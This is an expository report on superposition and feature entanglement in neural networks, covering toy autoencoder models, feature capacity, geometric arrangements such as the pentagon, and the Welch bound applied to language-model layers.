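# Superposition and entanglement of features as a limit on what single directions in a neural network mean

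## What it means for a direction in a network to have one meaning

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does from the numbers inside it, not only from its inputs and outputs. Much of this work depends on finding a pattern of internal activity that appears when the input has some property, and naming the pattern after that property, such as "French text" or "mentions a dog". The name is good if the pattern has that meaning and no other. A well-known reason to doubt this is that networks seem to store more properties than they have room to keep apart, so the patterns overlap, and reading or changing one also reads or changes some of the others.

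### Activations, directions and features

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and produces another. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations, and each comes from one unit, or neuron. A layer of m units therefore maps every input to a point in an m-dimensional space. A direction is a vector in that space, which specifies a fixed amount of each unit. A single neuron is the special case in which the amount is zero for every unit but one.

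The inner product compares two vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. If both vectors have length one, it equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Each unit in a network layer takes the inner product of its inputs and its weights, then applies a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A unit in the next layer can therefore access, in a single step, a property that lies along one direction, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues pointed out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the source of most of the present vocabulary.

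A feature is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, would include "cat plus car", which looks more like a mixture than a feature. The second, any property that people understand, would exclude an unknown chemical regularity that a protein-folding model may have found. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but admitted that it is slightly circular. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), instead defines a feature as a geometric structure in the network's activations that predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. To keep these usages separate, this report uses "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French", and "direction"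 for the vector that represents that property in the activations.

That a feature has a direction at all is an assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give it as a formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

h(x) ≈ f₁(x)·w₁ + f₂(x)·w₂ + … + f_d(x)·w_d

Here h(x) is the activation vector for input x, f₁(x) is the strength of the first feature in that input, w₁ is that feature's direction, and d is the number of features. Working out whether a text is in French may take a lot of nonlinear computation, but only the last step, from the feature's strength to the activations, is linear.

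The best-known early evidence came from word embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". More recently, researchers have read many properties from a model's activations with a weighted sum, and have changed a model's behaviour by adding a single direction to its activations. Barez and colleagues take this as support for a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some concepts have directions. They list several counterexamples to the strong form, in which all concepts do, including features that extend over more than one dimension. The weak form is enough here because the question of overlap arises only for features that have directions.

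### Composition and superposition

Connectionists and neuroscientists wrote about distributed representations long before the current work on language models. In these codes, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many items. Olah (2023) argued in *Distributed Representations* that the phrase covers two different strategies, and illustrated them with a set of coloured shapes from a 1989 paper by Thorpe.

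Suppose there are four colours and four shapes. A network could have one neuron for each of the sixteen coloured shapes, which is a local code, not a distributed one. It could also have four neurons for the colours and four for the shapes, and represent a red square by turning on two of the eight. This is composition, in which independent features combine. Someone who knows what the eight neurons stand for can read any of the sixteen objects, including one that has never come up before. Or the network could number the sixteen objects in binary, in no particular order, using only four neurons. This is superposition at its most extreme. It needs the fewest neurons, but no neuron stands for anything one could name, and for most colours and shapes, no weighted sum of the four neurons will pick them out.

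It is tempting to see the binary code as a more distributed version of the colour-and-shape code. Olah's point is that the two compete. With m on-off neurons there are 2^m possible patterns. If n features can occur in every combination, they use up 2^n patterns, so no more than m of them fit. If features never occur together, each needs only one pattern, and up to 2^m of them fit, though it then takes a nonlinear readout to get them back. (A readout is any procedure that recovers a feature's value from the activations.)

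Real features lie somewhere between. A page of text has a language, a topic and a tone, but it lacks nearly every other property a page could have. Researchers call this sparsity, meaning that only a small number k of the d features are active on any one input. Most combinations of features therefore never occur, so a network can use the patterns they would have taken up to store more features. Thorpe also described a mixed code of this kind, in which neurons A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. Each neuron takes part in a few features, and the natural unit of meaning is a direction, the sum of two neurons.

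### Two conditions for superposition

"Spread over many neurons" is too loose to test. Prieto and colleagues call a set of features superposed when it meets two conditions:

1. Interference: every feature in the set has a direction whose inner product with that of at least one other feature in the set is not zero.
2. Recoverability: some single readout recovers the value of every feature in the set to within a chosen error.

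The inner product of two feature directions is their overlap. To see what it does, take directions of length one and read feature i in the most obvious way, by the inner product of its direction with the activations. The result is

f_i + (overlap of i with j)·f_j, summed over every other feature j

The first term is the signal, and the rest is interference from other active features. If the directions for "French" and "mentions a dog" have an overlap of 0.2, an English text about a dog will register as slightly French. Changes carry over in proportion to the same overlap, so adding three units of the French direction to the activations raises the readout for dogs by 0.6. Two features are entangled when reading or changing one also registers or changes the other.

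Without the second condition, any set of overlapping vectors would qualify, even one from which no feature could be recovered. Whether a set of features meets this condition depends a good deal on the readout. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory and methods, works through the smallest possible case, in which one dimension stores two features, one as +1 and the other as −1. Each feature is independently on with probability p and otherwise off, and the activation is the first value minus the second. A ReLU readout takes a positive activation as the first feature and a negative one as the second, and errs only when both are on, which happens with probability p². If each feature is on 1% of the time, this readout accounts for about 99% of the variance of each. The best linear readout accounts for half, however rare the features are. A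 researcher who tries only linear readouts may therefore conclude that a feature is missing when the network has stored it quite well.

Definitions of superposition differ on whether it requires more features than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues define it that way, as d > m. A space of m dimensions can hold at most m directions at right angles to each other, so some overlap is then unavoidable. The two conditions of Prieto and colleagues can also hold when d ≤ m. Suppose one feature lies along (1, 0) and another along (0.5, 0.87), at 60 degrees to it. Their overlap is 0.5, so reading along the first direction picks up half of the second feature. But the vector (1, −0.58) has an inner product of one with the first direction and zero with the second, so it reads the first feature perfectly. The best vector for reading a feature can therefore differ from the vector that stores it. With more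 features than dimensions, no choice of reading vectors can cancel all of the interference.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Semanticity is the extent to which one can assign a meaning to a neuron or a direction. A monosemantic neuron has one meaning, and a polysemantic neuron has several, usually unrelated. Researchers proposed superposition largely to explain why so many neurons look polysemantic, though how many actually are is disputed. Superposition and polysemanticity are different, as a small example from Shi and colleagues shows, although the terms are often used as synonyms.

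Take two neurons and two features, the first feature along the axis of neuron 1 and the second along the axis of neuron 2. Both neurons are monosemantic. Now rotate the two feature directions together by 45 degrees, leaving the neurons where they are. The directions become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the neurons' activations become

neuron 1 = 0.71·f₁ − 0.71·f₂

neuron 2 = 0.71·f₁ + 0.71·f₂

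Each neuron now responds to both features, with one neuron responding negatively to the second, so every neuron in the layer is polysemantic. But the two directions are still at right angles, so their overlap is zero. Reading along the first direction gives 0.71 × neuron 1 + 0.71 × neuron 2, which is exactly f₁, so there is no interference and no information is lost. Rotating back makes both neurons monosemantic again.

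This matters in practice because the neuron axes are not special in some parts of a network. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Rotating the whole stream and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from it would leave the same model with completely different "neurons", so there is little reason to expect features to line up with the axes. Where a ReLU or similar function acts on each unit separately, the axes are special, and Elhage and colleagues call them a privileged basis. Features then have some tendency to line up with neurons during training, though often they still do not.

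Like rotation, random starting weights could explain polysemantic neurons without superposition. Lecomte and colleagues, whose work both surveys discuss, found polysemantic neurons even in networks with at least as many neurons as features. The random starting weights had put several features on the same neuron, and the pressure towards sparse activity during training kept them there. Barez and colleagues therefore describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

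If neurons are polysemantic because the features are rotated relative to the neuron axes, the right change of axes gives each feature its own axis. But no rotation can remove overlap between feature directions, because rotations preserve inner products.

### Close features, unrelated features and the angle between them

Interference can make a direction respond to features that are close to the one it is named for, or to unrelated ones. The closest are finer versions of the same feature. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, found a feature for apostrophes and, with a larger analysis, several variants that each respond to apostrophes in a particular context. (The network itself may make these distinctions, or the method of analysis may introduce them.) Features of one topic, such as the words "December" and "Christmas", are also close, though less so, and turn up in the same passages.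 Unrelated features, such as French text and dogs, neither share meaning nor tend to occur together.

Interference does less harm when the overlapping features are related. A readout for "Christmas" that responds somewhat to "December" will often be right anyway, and Prieto and colleagues found small networks that use such overlaps to reconstruct their input. A readout for French that responds to dogs is wrong. Overlap with a related feature also makes a direction's name vague rather than misleading, as it would be if the features were unrelated.

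The overlap between two features' directions does not reliably show how closely the features are related in meaning. Unrelated features may overlap because the network has too few dimensions to keep them apart. Features that exclude each other can share a line with little interference, one pointing each way, as in the one-dimensional example above, so "Monday" and "Tuesday" could have an overlap of −1 and still be close in meaning. Features that often occur together may need to be well apart so that a later layer can tell which is present, or they may work better close together, depending on the data and on what the network is trained to do.

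In an experiment that Shi and colleagues review, Bhalla and colleagues looked for groups of directions related to colours, days and temperatures in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They could separate the three groups by which directions were active together, but not by the angles between the directions.

### Six levels of claim about a feature

The claim "this direction means French" could be modest or very strong. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim by the evidence each needs. The table's examples all concern French text.

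| Level | What someone claims | A plain example |
|---|---|---|
| L1, representation | Some readout predicts the feature from the activations better than a guess made without them. | A classifier that sees the activations spots French more often than one that always bets on the commoner answer. |
| L2, accessibility | A readout of a stated kind recovers the feature's value to a stated accuracy. | One weighted sum of the activations accounts for 95% of the variance in how much of a text is French. |
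| L3, identification | Sample activations are enough to find the feature's own direction, up to its sign and scale. | An analyst with no labels finds the very vector that the network adds when it meets French. |
| L4, functional substitution | The network behaves as before when a reconstruction from features replaces the activations. | The model continues French and English prompts in the same way from the reconstruction. |
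| L5, causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the route claimed. | Removing the French component makes the model worse at predicting French words. |
| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts behaviour and internal states to which nobody fitted it. | The analyst says in advance what the model will do with a half-French sentence after an edit that nobody has tried. |

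Shi and colleagues warn against assuming that each of these levels includes the ones below it. In some cases, one level holds and another fails.

The local code has a neuron for every coloured shape, so a weighted sum can read out "red" perfectly by adding the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on. This satisfies L2. In Olah's view, however, the code has features only for coloured shapes and none for red, so the readout is a combination that the analyst put together.

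Good reconstruction does not establish L3 either. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. They then trained sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a long list. In one setting, two common designs accounted for about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a reasonably close match in the list.

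L5 has a measured case much like the example in the table. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that detect French text in the Pythia models, a family of open language models of different sizes, and then switched one off. Prediction error rose by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. A neuron detected French text in both models, but in the larger one it had little effect on behaviour.

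L4 can hold almost by construction. One method for tracing computations in language models replaces parts of the network with a more readable substitute and adds correction terms for whatever the substitute misses. The result matches the original network exactly on the prompt being studied, but this is little evidence that the substitute is accurate, because the correction terms contain everything it fails to explain.

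L6 is the hardest to reach. In a preliminary test from May 2026, which Shi and colleagues also review, a language model had to pick, from groups of three to five similar-looking features, the one that would steer a given prompt. A perfect ranking would score 0 and guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when given the inputs that activated each feature most strongly, and 0.355 when also given what each feature promotes in the output and what it connects to downstream. The connections helped, but prediction remained poor, and the test covered only ten groups.

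Overlap may matter more at some of the six levels than at others. A little interference hardly prevents a classifier from beating a blind guess. It does make a linear readout less accurate, though a nonlinear readout may avoid the problem. An edit along one direction changes the readouts of every feature that overlaps with it, including features nobody has named. So the question is at which levels overlap limits what a direction can be said to mean, and whether this happens with closely related features or unrelated ones.

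## A small autoencoder that packs unrelated features

Researchers suspected that networks store overlapping features well before anyone could demonstrate it. Arora and colleagues, for example, had suggested that the vector for a word with several senses might be a sum of one vector per sense. Such an idea is hard to test in a trained language model, because nobody has a list of the model's true features to compare with its directions. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training very small networks on artificial features they had designed. Most of the present theory of superposition starts from their model.

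### The model and its loss

The input is a list of d numbers, f₁ to f_d, one for each feature. Each number is independently set to zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise to a random value between 0 and 1, so the features are sparse when p is small. The numbers don't represent anything, and no features tend to occur together, so if two features' directions overlap, it cannot be because the features are related.

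The network compresses this list into m numbers and then tries to restore it:

h = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

A network that learns to reproduce its own input in this way is an autoencoder. Column i of the matrix W is w_i, the direction of feature i. The network reads the feature back by taking the inner product of h with the same w_i, adding a constant b_i (the bias), and applying the ReLU. The matrix WᵀW contains the overlap between every pair of feature directions. Perfect storage would need ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, which is impossible when d is larger than m.

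Training minimises the average of

I₁(f₁ − f′₁)² + I₂(f₂ − f′₂)² + … + I_d(f_d − f′_d)²

The weight I_i is the importance of feature i, and it stands in for how much the feature would help a real network with its task. For instance, a floppy-ear detector helps an image classifier a lot if the classifier has to tell many breeds of dog apart.

With five features of decreasing importance and only two dimensions, what the network learns depends on how sparse the features are. When they are dense, the trained network represents the two most important features at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, it represents four features as two pairs of opposite directions and drops only the least important. At 90%, it represents all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

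### Why sharing a dimension can pay

The two on-off features described earlier share one dimension, with one stored as +1 and the other as −1. The alternative is to store the first feature exactly and always read the second as off. This gives a squared error of 1 whenever the second feature is on, or p on average. Sharing misreads both features when both are on and makes no other errors, so its average squared error is 2p², which is less than p when p is below 1/2. If each feature is on 1% of the time, the average squared error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it, fifty times as much.

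The figure of 1/2 assumes that the autoencoder guesses zero for a dropped feature. Shi and colleagues point out that it is better to guess the feature's average value. This lowers the loss from dropping a feature to p(1 − p) and moves the crossover to p = 1/3, but sharing still gives a lower loss when features are sparse.

The gain comes from the ReLU. The ReLU readout leaves a fraction p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance unexplained, and this fraction shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer. The best linear readout explains half of the variance (R² = 1/2) however rare the features are.

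Elhage and colleagues found the same contrast in the loss of larger networks. Without the ReLU, and with inputs drawn from a bell curve, the loss behaves like

Σ_i I_i(1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j(w_i·w_j)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second rises with every overlap, whether positive or negative, and it is large enough that a linear network never gains by representing more than m features. It ends up with the m most important ones. With the ReLU, and on inputs where a single feature is active at full strength, the second sum becomes

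Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(w_i·w_j + b_j)²

A negative overlap now adds nothing to the loss, because the ReLU turns the negative reading into zero. A small positive overlap also adds nothing if the bias is negative enough to cancel it. As the features become sparser, a larger share of the non-empty inputs have just one active feature, so the total loss gets closer to this formula. Overlaps add to the loss again on inputs where several features are active together.

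### Three and five features in a plane

Three unit vectors in a plane can be spaced 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an inner product of −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with strength t, the three inner products are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero, so the readout is exact at any strength.

If two of the features are active with strength 1, the inner products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The network's readout detects the right two features but gives them half their true strength. A readout designed for inputs in which at least one of the three features is off would recover both values exactly from the same activations.

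If all three features are equally active, their contributions sum to zero, so the activation is the same as for an empty input and no readout can distinguish the two. More generally, adding the same amount to all three features leaves the activation unchanged. When features are sparse, losing this information adds the least to the average error, because the three are rarely active together.

In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with an overlap of 0.31, and non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart, with an overlap of −0.81. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey of open problems for mathematicians, considers two neighbours active at strength 1. Projecting the activation onto either of them gives 1.31, and the extra 0.31 comes from the other feature. In this case the activation has a negative inner product with each of the three inactive features,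 so a ReLU readout correctly gives zero for them.

The pentagon also has positive interference when only one feature is active, because both of that feature's neighbours then read 0.31. A negative bias can remove this, but it also lowers the active feature's reading, so the directions must be longer to compensate. With directions of length 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, a feature at strength 1 reads 1 and its neighbours read 0. But at strength 0.5 it reads only 0.28, and at any strength below 0.31 it reads 0. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained ended up with a compromise, with a slight negative bias and directions of adjusted length.

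Two features that are not neighbours cause a worse problem when both are active. If the features are numbered 1 to 5 around the pentagon, and features 1 and 3 are active at strength 1, their directions add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2, which lies between them. The activation is identical to the one for feature 2 alone at strength 0.62, so no readout can distinguish the two cases. Someone who had named direction 2 "French" after seeing it respond to French text would find that it also responds to text with two other properties and no French.

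At p = 5%, which Elhage and colleagues used for their pentagon experiments, about 20% of inputs have exactly one active feature. About 1% have exactly two active features that are not neighbours. The direction's name would be right most of the time, and the exceptions are rare enough to add little to the loss.

### The capacity of a feature

The pentagon stores more features than the triangle in the same two dimensions, and each of them gets less room. To measure this, Elhage and colleagues defined what they called a feature's dimensionality. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call the same quantity capacity:

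C_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)²

The sum in the denominator runs over all features, including i itself. If w_i is at right angles to every other direction, only its own term remains and C_i is 1. Each overlap adds to the denominator and lowers the capacity. In a triangle, for example, the denominator is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, so each feature has capacity 2/3. A feature that the network has dropped has capacity 0.

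| Arrangement | Features and dimensions | Overlaps | Capacity of each feature | Inputs that look the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 in 1 | −1 | 1/2 | both equally active, and none active |
| Triangle | 3 in 2 | −0.5 | 2/3 | all three equally active, and none active |
| Tetrahedron | 4 in 3 | −0.33 | 3/4 | all four equally active, and none active |
| Pentagon | 5 in 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 | 2/5 | two non-neighbours, and the feature between them |

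In each row, the capacities C_i add up to m, the number of dimensions, and no W can make their sum larger.

If the features are independent and have equal variance, a feature's capacity C_i is also the squared correlation between the feature and its linear readout along w_i, as Scherlis and colleagues note. A linear readout therefore explains only half of each feature's variance in an opposite pair, and only 40% in a pentagon. Because the capacities sum to at most m, linear readouts of m dimensions can explain at most m features' worth of variance in total under these assumptions, no matter how many features share the space. To explain more, a readout has to be nonlinear and exploit the sparsity.

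Elhage and colleagues measured these capacities in networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As the features became sparser, the average number of features per dimension rose unevenly, staying at two over a wide range of sparsity because the features were arranged in opposite pairs. The capacities of individual features clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8. The value 3/8 corresponds to a square antiprism, an arrangement of eight directions in three dimensions.

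The larger arrangements were often made of smaller ones at right angles to each other. For example, five features in three dimensions form a triangle in a plane and an opposite pair along the remaining axis. The three features in the triangle each have a capacity of 2/3 and the two in the pair each have 1/2, whereas an even split would give each feature 3/5. Features in separate groups don't overlap, so even in a very crowded network, each direction is entangled with only a handful of others. This probably keeps the loss down, since many features interfering at once would raise it.

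The shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem in physics, which concerns how charges that repel each other settle on a sphere. If only one feature is active at a time, all features are equally important, all directions have length one and the bias is zero, training amounts to spreading points over a sphere to minimise the sum of ReLU(w_i·w_j)² over all pairs. Unlike charges, which repel at every distance, directions 90 degrees or more apart do not affect each other.

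### When a feature gets its own dimension, a share or nothing

Each feature in the trained network has one of three outcomes. Elhage and colleagues mapped them in a phase diagram, like the ones physicists use to show at which temperatures and pressures a substance is solid, liquid or gas. Their diagram covers the case of two features and only one dimension to represent them, with sparsity on one axis and the importance of the second feature relative to the first on the other. They varied this relative importance from 0.1 to 10 and trained ten networks at each point.

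In the simpler version with on-off features, the boundaries follow from a short calculation. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance I. Dropping the second costs pI, dropping the first costs p, and sharing costs (1 + I)p². Sharing is cheapest when

p < min(I, 1) / (1 + I)

For equally important features this gives 1/2, as before. If one feature is ten times as important as the other, sharing helps only when p is below 1/11. Above that, the risk of an error on the important feature outweighs the benefit of keeping the minor one, so the important feature takes the whole dimension. Networks with 20 features and five dimensions followed the same pattern. As sparsity increased, the less important features began to share dimensions first and the most important ones last.

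The transitions can be abrupt. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues started with five features arranged in a regular pentagon and gradually made one of them rarer. The directions of the other four moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement switched to two opposite pairs that left out the rare feature, because this now had a lower loss than the pentagon. Training does not reliably find the better arrangement, so the researchers had to train each network several times and keep the best result.

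These diagrams compare a few candidate arrangements and can miss others. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly, leaving out the bias, and found an arrangement that they had not considered. When both features are important and often active, both weights can be about 0.71 with the same sign. The network then stores only the sum of the two features and reconstructs each as half of that sum. McGrath called such features confused. The direction therefore has a single meaning, but it represents neither feature separately, even though the two are independent. He also found that some of the transitions are gradual, which explains a blurred region in the original diagram.

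### The fourth-moment condition

Scherlis and colleagues explained the three outcomes by treating capacity as a budget of m, of which each feature can use at most 1. At the lowest loss, a little more capacity must reduce the loss at the same rate for every feature that shares dimensions, since otherwise moving capacity from one to another would reduce the loss further. A feature gets a dimension to itself if, even at a capacity of 1, adding more would reduce the loss faster than this common rate. It gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss more slowly than that rate.

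Whether any feature falls in between depends on how the gain changes as the feature's capacity grows. Scherlis and colleagues calculated this with a different model, in which the network computes a single number instead of restoring a list. The correct answer is the sum of v_i·f_i² over all features, where v_i is the importance of feature i. The network has fewer neurons than features, and each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Overlap between two features' directions adds an unwanted f_i·f_j term to the output.

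The answer turns on the fourth moment κ, the average of f_i⁴. (For variables with mean 0 and variance 1, this is also their kurtosis.) It is large when a variable is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. The gain from giving feature i a little more capacity is proportional to

[(κ − 1)·v_i / ((κ − 3)·C_i + 2)]²

If κ is greater than 3, the denominator grows with C_i, so each addition of capacity helps less than the last, and it makes sense to spread capacity over many features. If κ is less than 3, each addition helps more than the last, and it is best to give a whole dimension to each of the m most important features and drop the rest. The threshold of 3 is the fourth moment of a standard normal distribution.

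Sparser features have higher κ. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are spread evenly around zero, then κ = 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. Features share dimensions when their importance is between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ, where λ is a threshold that makes the capacities add up to m. The lower end of this range falls from about 77% of λ at p = 0.5 to about 1% of λ at p = 0.01, where nearly every feature gets some capacity.

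The condition is exact only for this quadratic model. The features in Elhage and colleagues' model are never negative and do not have mean 0, so the number 3 may not apply to them. However, Scherlis and colleagues trained networks of both kinds with three different nonlinear functions, and found the same general pattern of abrupt all-or-nothing changes at mild sparsity and a region of sharing at higher sparsity.

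The geometry of the two models differs much more. In the quadratic model, all features that share dimensions form one large group, rather than the small separate shapes that Elhage and colleagues saw. When the groups are small, one can choose axes that each mix only a few features, but in one large group every axis mixes many. How many other features a direction is entangled with therefore depends on the architecture and the task as well as on the degree of crowding.

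### Later theory of the shapes

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained the original autoencoder 3,200 times with 1,024 equally important features, varying the number of dimensions (m) from 16 to 512 and sparsity from 0 to 99%. In nearly all runs, the features' capacities added up to almost exactly m, so training used practically all the available capacity.

They then proved that if the budget is used up, the features divide into groups at right angles to one another, and the directions within each group form a tight frame. A tight frame covers its subspace evenly, meaning that for any vector in the subspace, the squared inner products with the group's directions add up to a fixed multiple of the vector's squared length. Opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons, tetrahedra and square antiprisms all satisfy this condition. Within a group, a feature's capacity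 is proportional to the squared length of its direction.

Scherlis and colleagues had already proved that any matrix W that uses its full capacity has this block structure. The newer work adds evidence that trained autoencoders come close to using their full capacity, and it gives a way to identify the shape of a group from the symmetries of its overlaps. Knowing that a group forms a tight frame is enough to determine its shape only when the group has one more feature than it has dimensions, as in a triangle or a tetrahedron.

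The fit is also worst where features are sparsest, and Ivanov and colleagues found some features spread over several groups there. This is a reason for caution, since the features of language models are probably very sparse. The researchers checked only in toy models that training uses the full capacity.

Even in this small network, it is unclear how much the loss rises when features are kept further apart. Elhage and colleagues removed superposition by penalising the hidden activations, but the loss went up. One of Levine's open problems is how low the loss can go if no two directions may overlap by more than a set amount. It is also not known whether penalising the average squared overlap during training would reduce the largest overlap.

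### What the model leaves out

Several other researchers reproduced the main results soon after publication, so there is little doubt about what these small networks do. It is less certain which results carry over to large networks. Elhage and colleagues thought superposition itself would probably generalise, but wrote that some of the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably partly specific to the toy model.

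The features are independent in the main experiments. Real features often occur together or exclude each other, and the arrangements changed when Elhage and colleagues built such patterns into the data. The model is therefore a good guide to how unrelated features overlap, but a poor one for closely related features.

The features are also known in advance, so anyone can read the direction of feature 2 from the second column of W and check what else activates it. In a language model, researchers have only the activations and the weights, and must estimate the feature directions before measuring how much they overlap.

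The autoencoder only stores features and is trained to recover all of them. A layer in a language model has to compute new features from old ones and pass on whatever later layers use. Elhage and colleagues also trained a second kind of network to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons, and when the features were sparse, it too used neurons for several features at once. But the results on capacity and geometry come only from the storage task. They also don't show how individual neurons behave, because the autoencoder's hidden layer, like the residual stream, has no special axes.

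## A million features in 4,096 dimensions

The pentagon stores two and a half features per dimension. A layer of a language model is probably far more crowded, though nobody knows by how much. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) cites a count of about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, an older language model. The researchers who made that count thought the true number might be orders of magnitude higher. A more modest case, with a million features (d) in a layer of 4,096 dimensions (m), has about 244 features per dimension.

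### The overlap that no arrangement can avoid

Put the million feature directions, each of length one, side by side as the columns of a matrix W. The matrix WᵀW then contains every overlap, with ones on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches its own special directions, have three useful properties:

- They add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is d.
- Their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries.
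- At most m of them differ from zero, because the directions lie in m dimensions.

A fixed total split among m numbers has the smallest sum of squares when the numbers are equal. Here each would be d/m, so the squared entries of WᵀW add up to at least m·(d/m)² = d²/m. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves the overlaps between different features:

Σ_{i≠j} (w_i·w_j)² ≥ d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m

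For the layer above this is about 243 million, or 243 per feature. Each feature has 999,999 others to overlap with, so the average squared overlap is at least 0.000243. The largest overlap cannot be smaller than the square root of that average, which gives the Welch bound:

max |w_i·w_j| ≥ √((d − m) / (m(d − 1))) ≈ 0.0156

An overlap of 0.0156 corresponds to an angle of 89.1 degrees. To meet the Welch bound exactly, every pair must overlap by the same amount, as Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, explain. (The pentagon meets the bound on the total but not the Welch bound, because its overlaps come in two sizes.)

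Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) show in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that both bounds hold for any set of linear readouts that return each feature at its true strength, even if they don't read each feature along its own direction. Different reading vectors can redistribute the interference, but its total across the million features is still at least 243 million.

Random directions come close to this minimum. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical overlap of 1/√4,096 = 0.0156, and their average squared overlap is 0.4% above the lower bound. For this reason, Borobia and colleagues object to treating closeness to the bound as a sign that training found an efficient arrangement, as researchers have sometimes done. Trained directions do slightly worse than random ones. In 40 published sets of directions from trained models, the interference left by the best linear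 readout was between 0.6% and 20% above the minimum.

The Welch bound also hardly changes once features far outnumber dimensions, rising only from 0.0153 for 100,000 features to 0.0156 for ten million. The total number of features therefore has little effect on how much two typical features overlap, and interference depends much more on how many are active at once.

### A hundred unrelated features and one close one

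Suppose a text has 100 active features, none of them related to French, and someone reads the French direction. Each active feature contributes its strength times its overlap with French, or about 0.0156 if its strength is 1. If the signs are random, most of these contributions cancel, and the sum has a typical size of √100 × 0.0156 ≈ 0.16, compared with the 1 that French itself would contribute at the same strength. For k active features in m dimensions, the typical size is √(k/m). *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same estimate.

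If a closely related feature, such as "text in Occitan", has a direction with a cosine of 0.5 with the French direction, it contributes 0.5 on its own. It would take 1,024 unrelated features, all active on the same text, to produce interference of that size, since √(1,024/4,096) = 0.5.

This comparison depends on several assumptions, the most important being that the overlaps have mixed signs. If all the overlaps were positive, for example because every direction shared a common component, the contributions would add up instead of cancelling. A hundred unrelated features would then contribute 1.6, and 32 of them would match the close one. The comparison also assumes equal strengths, and a close feature at strength 0.1 would contribute only 0.05. Finally, it holds only for texts in which the close feature is active. Averaged over all texts, the squared interference from the hundred unrelated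 features is 0.024, while the close feature contributes 0.25 times the fraction of texts in which it appears, so it has to appear in about one text in ten to match them.

The cosine of 0.5 is also an assumption. The two bounds don't require any pair of features to overlap by more than 0.0156, and 50 close features at 0.5 would account for only 12.5 of a feature's 243 units of squared overlap. A shortage of dimensions therefore explains faint background interference from unrelated features, but a large overlap between two particular features needs another explanation, such as the data or the way the network uses them.

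Interference from close features is also easier to remove. As with the two directions at 60 degrees in the first section, a different reading vector can cancel Occitan completely and still return French at full strength. This vector removes an error of 0.5, and because it is 1.15 times as long, the background from the hundred unrelated features rises only from 0.16 to 0.18. The million unrelated features are too many to cancel in this way.

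Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, take this to an extreme. They add one large shared vector to every feature direction and a different shared vector to every reading vector. The feature directions become nearly parallel, but linear readouts can still recover the features if the layer is wider by a constant factor. For this to work, the overlap between one feature's reading vector and another feature's direction must be small. If both kinds of vector must have length close to one, this construction is impossible, and different features again need directions nearly at right angles to each other.

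### Why so many directions fit

In three dimensions only three directions can be at right angles, and allowing a few degrees of slack makes no room for a fourth. In high-dimensional spaces, a little slack makes room for many more. Suppose each of d directions has m = 4,096 entries, each set to +1/64 or −1/64 by a coin flip. The overlap of two such directions is the average of m random signs, and the chance that it exceeds μ in size is at most 2·exp(−mμ²/2). This chance shrinks exponentially as m grows, while the number of pairs grows only as d². Some choice of directions therefore keeps every overlap below μ as long as d is less than about exp(mμ²/4).

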